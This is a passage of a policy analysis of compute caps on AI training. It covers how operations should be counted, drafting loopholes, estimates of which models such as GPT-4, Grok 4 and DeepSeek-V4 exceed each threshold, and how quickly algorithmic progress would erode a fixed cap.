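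With this exception, ten merged models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, while the Commission's rule would count them as 9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues concede that developers could use the exception to hide compute and say regulators may have to reconsider it. For a ban, adding up the compute of all the models seems the safer default, even if it overstates the abilities of some merged models.

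### Low-precision arithmetic

Halving the number of bits used to store each number typically lets a chip perform twice as many operations per second. Training has moved from 32 bits per number to 16, and increasingly to 8.

If a cap counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, a developer could perform twice as many operations by using 8-bit precision. The model would probably be more capable, because precision has little effect on capability at a given number of operations. If 8-bit operations did not count at all, the cap would not limit developers who used them.

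The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. MIRI counts the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as one and a 32-bit operation as about two.

Some experimental models replace most multiplications with additions of very small numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual factor of 6 operations per parameter and token could fall to 0.16 for such a model. They derive 0.16 from the energy each operation consumes, not from a count of operations. A regulator who accepted this figure would let developers train on about 38 times as much data under the same cap. A literal reading of "floating-point operations" could also exclude arithmetic on whole numbers, which is why Heim and Koessler use the term "operations" instead.

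Even with these choices settled, measurements differ. Erben and colleagues compared 23 estimates based on hardware with estimates based on model size and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a run that a developer estimates at 9 × 10^24 FLOP might take 1.17 × 10^25. Under a cap of 10^25, a regulator would have to decide whether the best estimate or the upper end of the error range must stay below the cap.

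### Computation at the time of use

Several methods improve a model's results by using more compute after training. A reasoning model produces many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers can also have a model write many answers and select the best, or search through possible solutions.

The compute a model uses to reason before answering does not count towards a training cap. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses about 100 times as much, but its training total stays the same. A developer who has reached the cap can therefore still get better performance from the model by having it reason for longer.

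Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws largely assume that progress comes from larger pre-training runs. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to run a model from thresholds for developers, because the model's users decide how much to use. They would count it only when developers use it to train a model. That is reasonable for a threshold that triggers testing, but a cap meant to prevent dangerous capabilities has to address them wherever they come from.

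*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why MIRI still concentrates on training. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, and they could hardly verify that every copy was gone. Barnett accepts that reasoning models may make it necessary to monitor how models are used. But if a model is dangerous only when run with a lot of compute, it may need large clusters that inspectors already watch.

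### What a speed limit restricts

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both add a limit on computing speed, in FLOP/s, to the training cap. Aguirre argues that limiting use as well as training would probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence.

His limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to an AI system, which may consist of many connected models and other software. It restricts how much computing the system can do per second, and so how many copies of a model can work together at full speed. A model with a trillion active parameters could process up to 50 million tokens per second, enough for 500,000 copies working at 100 tokens per second each. The limit would therefore not affect an ordinary user or a fairly large team of AI agents.

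Aguirre's other limit, a total of 10^27 FLOP, includes the compute used to run a model, so a system that worked more slowly for longer would eventually reach it.

The lower limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to computing clusters, so it slows both training and use. Inspectors could check it by looking at the hardware, whereas checking Aguirre's limit requires them to know which computations belong to the same system.

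The most practical objection to a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is that it is unclear what the limit should apply to. A company that serves millions of customers may far exceed it in total, even though the conversations are unrelated. If the limit applied to the whole company, it would restrict an ordinary business. If it applied to each connected system, regulators would have to decide when separate copies that exchange messages become one system.

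A speed limit also does little about a model that is dangerous when run on a few chips, the case that worries Barnett. As with training, better methods could let a system do more with the same number of operations. Aguirre himself notes that faster chips will bring ever smaller clusters under the rules, eventually perhaps single chips. He expects opposition over privacy and surveillance, and concedes that government control of this kind resembles nationalising computing.

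### Loopholes as drafting problems

If the rules leave out a kind of compute, developers have more reason to use it. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that technical ambiguities could create loopholes and undermine compute-based rules. Erben and colleagues add that under any definition, developers benefit from designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

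Some of these gaps come from what a limit applies to. In MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, the Article IV limits apply to each training run, and the article does not specify when successive runs count as one. A developer would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, so the treaty's agency could notice a series of runs and object. But a rule that adds up all training of the same model would be clearer.

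Other gaps arise when the same computation counts in one situation and not in another. Under the Commission's rules, a developer can exclude the compute used to generate a dataset from the total by publishing the data. This exclusion does little harm when the total only determines who must report, but under a ban it could determine whether a run is legal.

Erben and colleagues would by default count any computation that directly updates the final model, and would require a reason for each exception. Aguirre would count much more by default, which leaves fewer gaps but makes the total less certain. Yet Aguirre also wants hard limits to be as unambiguous as possible. A developer who faces criminal penalties needs to know before starting a run whether it is legal, which is hard if the answer depends on everything that might have influenced the data.

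Exceptions for safety work are particularly difficult. Casper and colleagues want accounting rules that do not discourage developers from reducing risks. The Commission's rules are consistent with this because they exclude evaluations that only test a model, on the grounds that testing does not make it more capable. Erben and colleagues oppose a broader exception for safety training because such training can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate. MIRI's treaty would let its executive council approve exceptions, including for runs above the cap, by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology.

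Regulators will also have to revise the rules as training methods change. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer may plan a model around a technique that does not count, and the definition may then change before release. The developer would face additional duties under the AI Act, but a cap could make the finished model illegal. Any change to the counting rules would therefore need a provision for runs that have already begun.

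## Which existing models fall above and below each line

Most leading developers don't publish how much compute they use to train their models, so outsiders must estimate which models exceed a given cap. The most detailed estimates come from Epoch AI, whose list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025. Some Chinese developers have published parameter and training-token counts for newer models, so outsiders can calculate pre-training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens.

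The table shows the highest of four possible caps (10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP) that each model exceeds.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest line exceeded | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 7.2 × 10^23 | None | High |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 10^24 | High, pre-training only |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10^24 | 10^24 | High, pre-training only |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | High |
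| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10^24, perhaps 10^25 | High, pre-training only |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 1 to 2 × 10^25 | Probably 10^25 | Speculative, amount of data assumed |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 | Low |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 3.4 × 10^25 | 10^25 | Low |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 | High |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 from test scores, 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 from hardware | 10^25, perhaps 10^26 | Low |
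| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Probably 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 10^26 | High |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Approximate |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | Undisclosed | Unknown | None |

No model in the table is known to exceed 10^27 FLOP. Uncertainty about training compute matters most for models close to a cap. For example, Epoch AI thinks training Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could be above or below 10^26.

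### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Epoch AI looks for large models by checking recent releases from companies with enough hardware to train them, benchmark leaderboards (including some that focus on Chinese models), and the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. It does not count fine-tuned versions of a model separately.

The method for estimating a model's training compute depends on what the developer has disclosed. The estimate for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B uses the parameter count and the amount of training data. The estimate for GPT-4 uses the number of chips and how long they ran. The estimate for Mistral Large comes from dividing the known training cost by the price of renting chips.

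If a developer discloses too little for any of these methods, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the undisclosed model's compute from its score, and takes the median of the estimates. Because newer models get better scores from the same compute, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

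To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known training compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. Some errors would have put a model on the wrong side of a cap. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate based on its scores was 1.5 × 10^25.

Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models. It lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as above 10^25 FLOP without giving a figure. It reasons that the developers had enough hardware and probably built these models on others above the line. For video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, it compared the quality of their videos with that of videos from a Meta model trained on slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

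Of the 33 models on the list, Epoch AI gives nine a high-precision estimate and 14 a low-precision one. It calls the other ten speculative, and eight of those have no figure. It found another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but could be above it.

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute depend heavily on the method used. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, that comes to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. For the benchmark-based estimate to be right, they would have had to run at about 20% of peak speed or less.

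The hardware estimate seems more plausible. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and inferring compute from scores underestimates it for models that perform poorly for their size and overestimates it for unusually efficient ones. Epoch AI did not estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores because that model was newer than the ones used for comparison, so the result would probably have been too high.

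A developer's statement can sometimes settle whether a model falls above or below a line. In early 2025, Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a comment Willison (2025) posted on his blog. Anthropic added that its future models would be much bigger.

### Chinese open-weight models near 10^25 FLOP

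Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish the number of parameters and training tokens. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). That works out to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 used.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls above or below the 10^25 FLOP line. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. Post-training would push the total above 10^25 if it added just over 3%.

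Post-training may well have added more compute. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each of several areas, such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all the experts. If post-training made up 20% of the total, as Erben and colleagues estimate for the earlier DeepSeek-R1, V4-Pro took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. But under the European Commission's rules, the compute used to train a teacher model does not count. Whether V4-Pro would exceed a 10^25 cap could therefore depend on whether the experts count as teachers.

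Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in 2026, is larger. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters, so pre-training would cross the 10^25 FLOP line at about 16 trillion tokens. K3 would stay just below the line if it were trained on as many tokens as Kimi K2, but would take 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP with as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Developers have tended to use more data over time, so K3 is probably above the line.

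Models near 10^25 FLOP are not far behind the best. According to DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro trails the leading models by about three to six months in reasoning. Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. So a cap of 10^25 FLOP would not have kept developers far from the frontier in 2026, because they had learned to train more capable models with the same compute.

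### The undisclosed models of 2026

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the same index, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the training compute of any of these models. Epoch AI's table of models has no compute figure for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May.

That same month, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may have taken place since. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, also note that companies may train large models without announcing them, so even a complete list of public models could leave some out.

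In 2025, companies had good reasons not to attempt a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that such a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of the year. It would probably have needed about half of them for three months, while also needing chips to serve its users and run experiments. Josh You did not expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027. Some people thought xAI might already have completed one, but the article calls that claim dubious.

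Companies have far more hardware now. In December 2025, Lee estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month. That would be 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP a month, enough to reach 10^27 in just over two months. OpenAI's computing capacity has grown about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At 40% utilisation, a tenth of this capacity could perform 10^27 FLOP in less than six months.

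None of this proves that anyone has crossed 10^27, but the public can no longer be confident, as it was when Aguirre proposed a cap at that level, that every existing model falls below it.

### Projected and known models above 10^26 FLOP

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. A model counts as notable if, for example, it sets a performance record, is widely used or costs a lot to train. The projection was about 10 models in a conservative scenario and about 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030, the number would rise to 235 in the main projection, 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

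Epoch AI made the projection in three steps. First, it estimated the size of each year's largest training run from hardware spending, the price of computing power and the length of training runs. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest much as they had been since 2010, adjusting for how many developers train close to the maximum. Finally, it multiplied that distribution by the expected number of new models per year. For the main projection, it assumed that the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold per year.

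With less than a month to go, only Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 have published estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. GPT-4.5 would be a fourth if the hardware estimate is right. This is well below even the conservative scenario, but it is weak evidence against the projection because the leading developers have published no figures for the many models they have released since.

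Some evidence suggests that the largest training runs grew more slowly than projected, at least for a while. If they had grown 4.6-fold per year from Grok 4, the largest run by December 2026 would have taken about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but in late 2025 You expected nobody to reach even a quarter of that before 2027. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues wrote in April 2024 that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if growth continued, but the first model that Epoch AI places above that level, Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

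The true number of models above 10^26 is probably higher than four, given how much hardware the large developers have. Public information is not enough to tell whether it is closer to 10 or 30, so a regulator would need to get the figures from the developers.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about half a year earlier.

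The main reason was that, around September 2024, developers found ways to train reasoning models that made additional post-training much more useful. Post-training had typically taken about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that with these methods a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

In an example with round numbers, a developer would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training would be enough. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

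OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more training data for reasoning. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

Epoch AI compares only the final training runs. OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than it did for GPT-4.5, because its estimated spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of the experiments this spending paid for would not count towards a cap under the counting rules proposed so far.

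In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including GPT-5, took less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which would be less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training runs grew about fivefold per year over the same period. Grok 4 had the largest, but it was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer.

"Near the frontier" can mean near the compute used for the largest model or near the compute used for the most capable ones. In late 2025, the largest known training run used about eight times as much compute as the upper end of the range for most of the best models. A cap just above Grok 4 would have left the developers of those models plenty of room to scale up. A cap of 6 × 10^25 FLOP would have let them keep training at the same scale but stopped xAI from repeating its largest runs.

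The gap may have closed since then. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Developers had been increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. Epoch AI thought this pace could not last much more than a year, after which pre-training would become attractive again. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, tripling it roughly doubles the total. Without compute figures for GPT-6 Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can check the GPT-6 forecast.

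### What each cap would stop

A cap of 10^27 FLOP, as in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan, would allow a developer to repeat every training run of known size. A run as large as Grok 4's would use half the cap. *A Narrow Path* would also limit the computing speed of each cluster, and a single cluster at that limit would take about four years to complete the run.

None of the four proposals sets its cap at 10^26, the level at which three US state laws require developers to report. A cap there would prohibit training runs as large as those of Grok-3 and Grok 4, and possibly those of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5. It would still allow a model with more than four times the training compute of GPT-4.

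The 10^25 FLOP cap in *Building the Pause Button* would prohibit a training run as large as that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It would also rule out repeating the training of Llama 3.1 405B and the other models Epoch AI lists above that threshold, if Epoch's estimates are right. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each used about a third of the compute the cap allows, so they would remain legal.

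MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would rule out those two as well, along with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It would even rule out Falcon-180B, which took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and was the largest downloadable model that Rahman and colleagues knew of in April 2024. But 86% of the downloadable models in their data took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's agreement would let developers train models of that size if they submitted to monitoring.

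MIRI's monitoring would cover many training runs. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, ten times the level at which that monitoring would begin.

Most of the proposals would let people keep using models trained before the cap took effect, so even the strictest cap would leave today's models available.

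## How fast a fixed cap loosens

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a fixed cap loosens exponentially. After t years:

effective compute of a run at the cap = cap × r^t

At 3x a year, a run at the cap after three years is equivalent to a run with 27 times as much compute when the cap was set. The multiple is 1,000 at 10x a year and 216,000 at 60x. Researchers have published central estimates at all three rates. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measured different things. Nobody has measured r under a cap. The estimates come from years in which the largest training runs kept growing, and some of the gains may have depended on that growth.

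### Two ways to measure algorithmic progress

Anson Ho, in a 2026 post for Epoch AI's newsletter, divides the existing estimates by method. Some researchers choose a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and draw a trend line through their compute plotted against release date. If one model reached the score with 10^25 FLOP and another matched it a year later with 10^24, the compute needed fell tenfold in a year.

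A trend line is reliable only if equal scores mean equal capability in old and new models, and if the first model to reach a score was reasonably efficient for its time. It is also usually based on a handful of models, so one unusual pair can distort it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A trend fitted to that pair alone would show a fivefold gain every month, or about a 240-million-fold (5^12) gain every year.

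Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. A simple version is:

score = a + b × log10(training compute) + c × release date

Here b is the number of points a developer gains from ten times as much compute, and c is the number gained in a year at constant compute. If b is 10 and c is 5, a year of better methods adds as many points as using 10^(5/10) ≈ 3.2 times as much compute.

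A statistical model uses more data but needs stronger assumptions. This one assumes that extra compute is equally useful at every date and scale, and that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho made the assumption about developers in one of his papers and now calls it "clearly false". Ignoring differences between companies can make them look like progress over time.

Both methods are poor at measuring the gains from reasoning training, because there is little public data on post-training compute. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

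### The estimates and their weaknesses

The best-known estimate, about 3x a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They studied the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a total efficiency gain of roughly 22,000-fold. With updated data, their 95% interval runs from 1.5x to 64x a year. Parker Whitfill of MIT objected that differences between developers could bias the result and that growth might have been up to nine times slower, an objection Ho calls potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

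Ho and other colleagues made new estimates in 2025 of 6x from their main approach, 20x from a different regression and 10x from trend lines. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated about 3.5x. To estimate how much extra compute helps when methods stay fixed, they used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of several sizes trained with the same methods.

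In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3x a year. They found that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year between April 2024 and October 2025. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices to get their estimate.

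This figure describes the cost of using a model, not of training it. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks distillation explains most of it, because small models learn from the best models and improve as those do. A small model is cheap to run even if its developer trained it for a very long time. The match with the 3x estimate for training is therefore weak evidence for that estimate.

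The highest figure appears in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who was lead author on MIRI's example treaty. He drew trend lines at several score levels for models released between 2023 and 2025. The mean of the slopes, weighted by his own judgement, is algorithmic progress of about 60x a year, while the median is 16x. For the following year he expected 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

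The mean is very sensitive to outliers, and one of Scher's trend lines implied a gain of 30,000x a year. That line starts with Grok-3, whose score Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with less than a tenth of the estimated compute. Methods did not improve tenfold in that week, and xAI had probably used more compute than the result required. The trend lines also follow the lowest compute figures, so an underestimate for one model makes progress look faster. Scher also used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort, which attributes to training gains that come partly from the compute used to run the model.

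Ho's own best guess in 2026, counting all training compute, was 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He admits the number might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year | Value of a fixed cap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x (1.5x to 64x) | 27 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3.5x (2x to 40x) | 43 times |
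| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6x (2x to 50x) | 216 times |
| Ho at Epoch AI (2026) | All training | 10x (2x to 50x) | 1,000 times (8 to 125,000) |
| Scher at MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16x | 4,096 times |
| Scher at MIRI, weighted mean | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60x | 216,000 times |

Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 50 times as much compute as a cap of 10^25 would allow. Better training methods would close that gap in about three and a half years if efficiency improved 3x a year, in 20 months at 10x, and in less than a year at 60x. MIRI's cap of 10^24 would allow 500 times less compute than Grok 4 used. Closing that gap would take 5.7 years, 2.7 years or 18 months at the same three rates.

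OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 (about 3 × 10^23 FLOP), but it scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ho infers an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year from how MMLU scores rose with compute in other GPT models.

Over five years, that compounds to between 32 and about 3,100 times. A developer who used no more compute than GPT-3 took could therefore train a model in 2025 that would have needed between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP with GPT-3's methods. But if OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b on the outputs of larger models, some of the gain may have come from outside its training run. A cap in force since 2020 would have ruled out those larger models.

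### Gains that grow with scale

Most estimates assume that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor for models of every size, so one that halves it for a small model also halves it for a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this assumption by trying to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain with individual inventions.

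They trained small language models with and without a series of improvements, including the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Together the improvements cut the training compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying their separate effects gives a larger figure, 21.7, because some of the effects overlap.

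Larger runs explained much of the missing gain. The researchers fitted the same kind of curve to both designs:

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. These exponents imply that its advantage grows with compute to the power 0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, extrapolation suggests that switching from the LSTM to the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352.

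The other change that depended strongly on scale was a better balance between model size and training data. Until 2022, developers following the standard advice made their models too large for their data. Correcting this cut the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 at the same scale. All other changes contributed 2.6x, bringing the total reduction to about 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Using an earlier version of the results, Ho calculated 2.23x a year at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, after three years a developer under a fixed cap could train a model that would have needed 11 times as much compute when the cap was set.

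In this account, developers made one large switch, to the Transformer, and then gained more from it each time they scaled up. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of Transformers improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with simpler Transformers. A regulator needs to compare new methods with those already in use when the cap takes effect, at the amount of compute the cap allows.

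*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, applies the results to caps. With the actual growth in compute, methods became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, they would have become only 155 times as efficient, or about 1.9x a year, with most of that gain coming from the single switch to the Transformer. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would hold better than MIRI assumed when it cited gains of 3x a year to justify restricting research.

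The evidence for this is thin. The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs used less than 10^17, so the curves are extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The experiments also leave out post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works better at scale too, because a model must succeed at some of its attempts before it can learn from them, but finds no conclusive evidence for this.

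### Gains from better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10x a year would amount to a factor of a million between them. Ho doubts their designs differ enough to explain this and thinks much of the gain came from data. Beren Millidge had argued the same in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they filter heavily, generate synthetic text for the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars on data.

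Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much progress came from better training recipes and how much from better data. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, while the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains hardly depended on each other.

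Together, data and recipes improved by 1.57x a year. At that rate, training at a fixed cap after three years would be equivalent to training with only about four times as much compute at the start. Patel and Han think their figure is too low for the frontier, because they tested no synthetic data or post-training and their runs were too small to benefit from some of the recipes. But the gains from filtering could shrink in larger models, which have room to learn from both mediocre and good text.

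Byrnes's comparison of two models suggests a similar rate. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a recent small model, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, more efficient use of the hardware for 2.5, better learning methods for 5 and better data for 8. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, so the gain under a cap written in FLOP is about 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7x a year.

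Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, suspects that the figure includes work to keep larger clusters running efficiently and to adapt training to new chips. Such work saves a company time and money but does not loosen a cap on operations.

### Which gains would continue under a cap

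Once a cap stops training runs from growing, benefits that increase with scale stop increasing. A developer at the cap would keep the benefits of that scale and could look for methods that only work there. Few researchers have been able to experiment with 10^25 FLOP, so many of these methods may be undiscovered. Forethought therefore thinks scale dependence could also raise the expected rate of progress at constant compute.

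Better data does not require larger runs, so a cap would do little to stop data from improving. Ho points out that models improved over the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Filtering is limited, though, because it only selects from existing text.

Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% of the compute. But Ho notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation does not improve what developers can achieve at the frontier with 10^25 FLOP.

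The rate therefore depends on how the cap compares with existing models. Scher measured how fast developers catch up with capabilities that someone has already reached. Under a cap far below existing models, developers could catch up quickly at first by learning from those models, then would slow down as they approached the same level. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP loosened 60-fold a year, after three years it would allow capabilities that would have needed 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the start, over 400 times the compute used for Grok 4. Developers could not get that far by learning from existing models, so 60x is a poor basis for a three-year projection. Under a cap above every existing model, the slower frontier rate would apply from the start. The evidence for that rate fits a range of about 2x to 10x a year better than any single number.

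Whitfill and colleagues offer a model of why progress might slow further. They assume that it depends on the compute available for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of current methods and E is the compute spent on experiments. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and λ measures how much running more experiments speeds up progress. If E grows at a constant rate, A grows exponentially, at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If E stops growing, A keeps rising, but more and more slowly. With β = 1, for example, efficiency that was initially growing 3.5x a year would grow about 5x over three years, instead of the 43x it would reach if that rate held.

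A cap on single training runs leaves the number of experiments unlimited, so E would keep growing as companies bought chips. The limits on chip production proposed by MIRI and by Al Ramiah and colleagues would affect E more directly. The model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress, so it will underestimate progress if AI systems can supply better ideas for the same experiments.

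### Whether a cap would slow innovation

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett examined how much compute researchers needed to develop today's methods. He listed 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. He also recorded the speed of the hardware.

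A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. A limit of eight H100s, half the number at which MIRI's agreement would require monitoring, would also have allowed about half. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, because they compute the same result more efficiently and researchers can check them without a full training run. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

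His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and everything that companies keep secret, all of which would raise the true compute total. But the researchers had no reason to save compute, and under a cap they would have been more careful with it.

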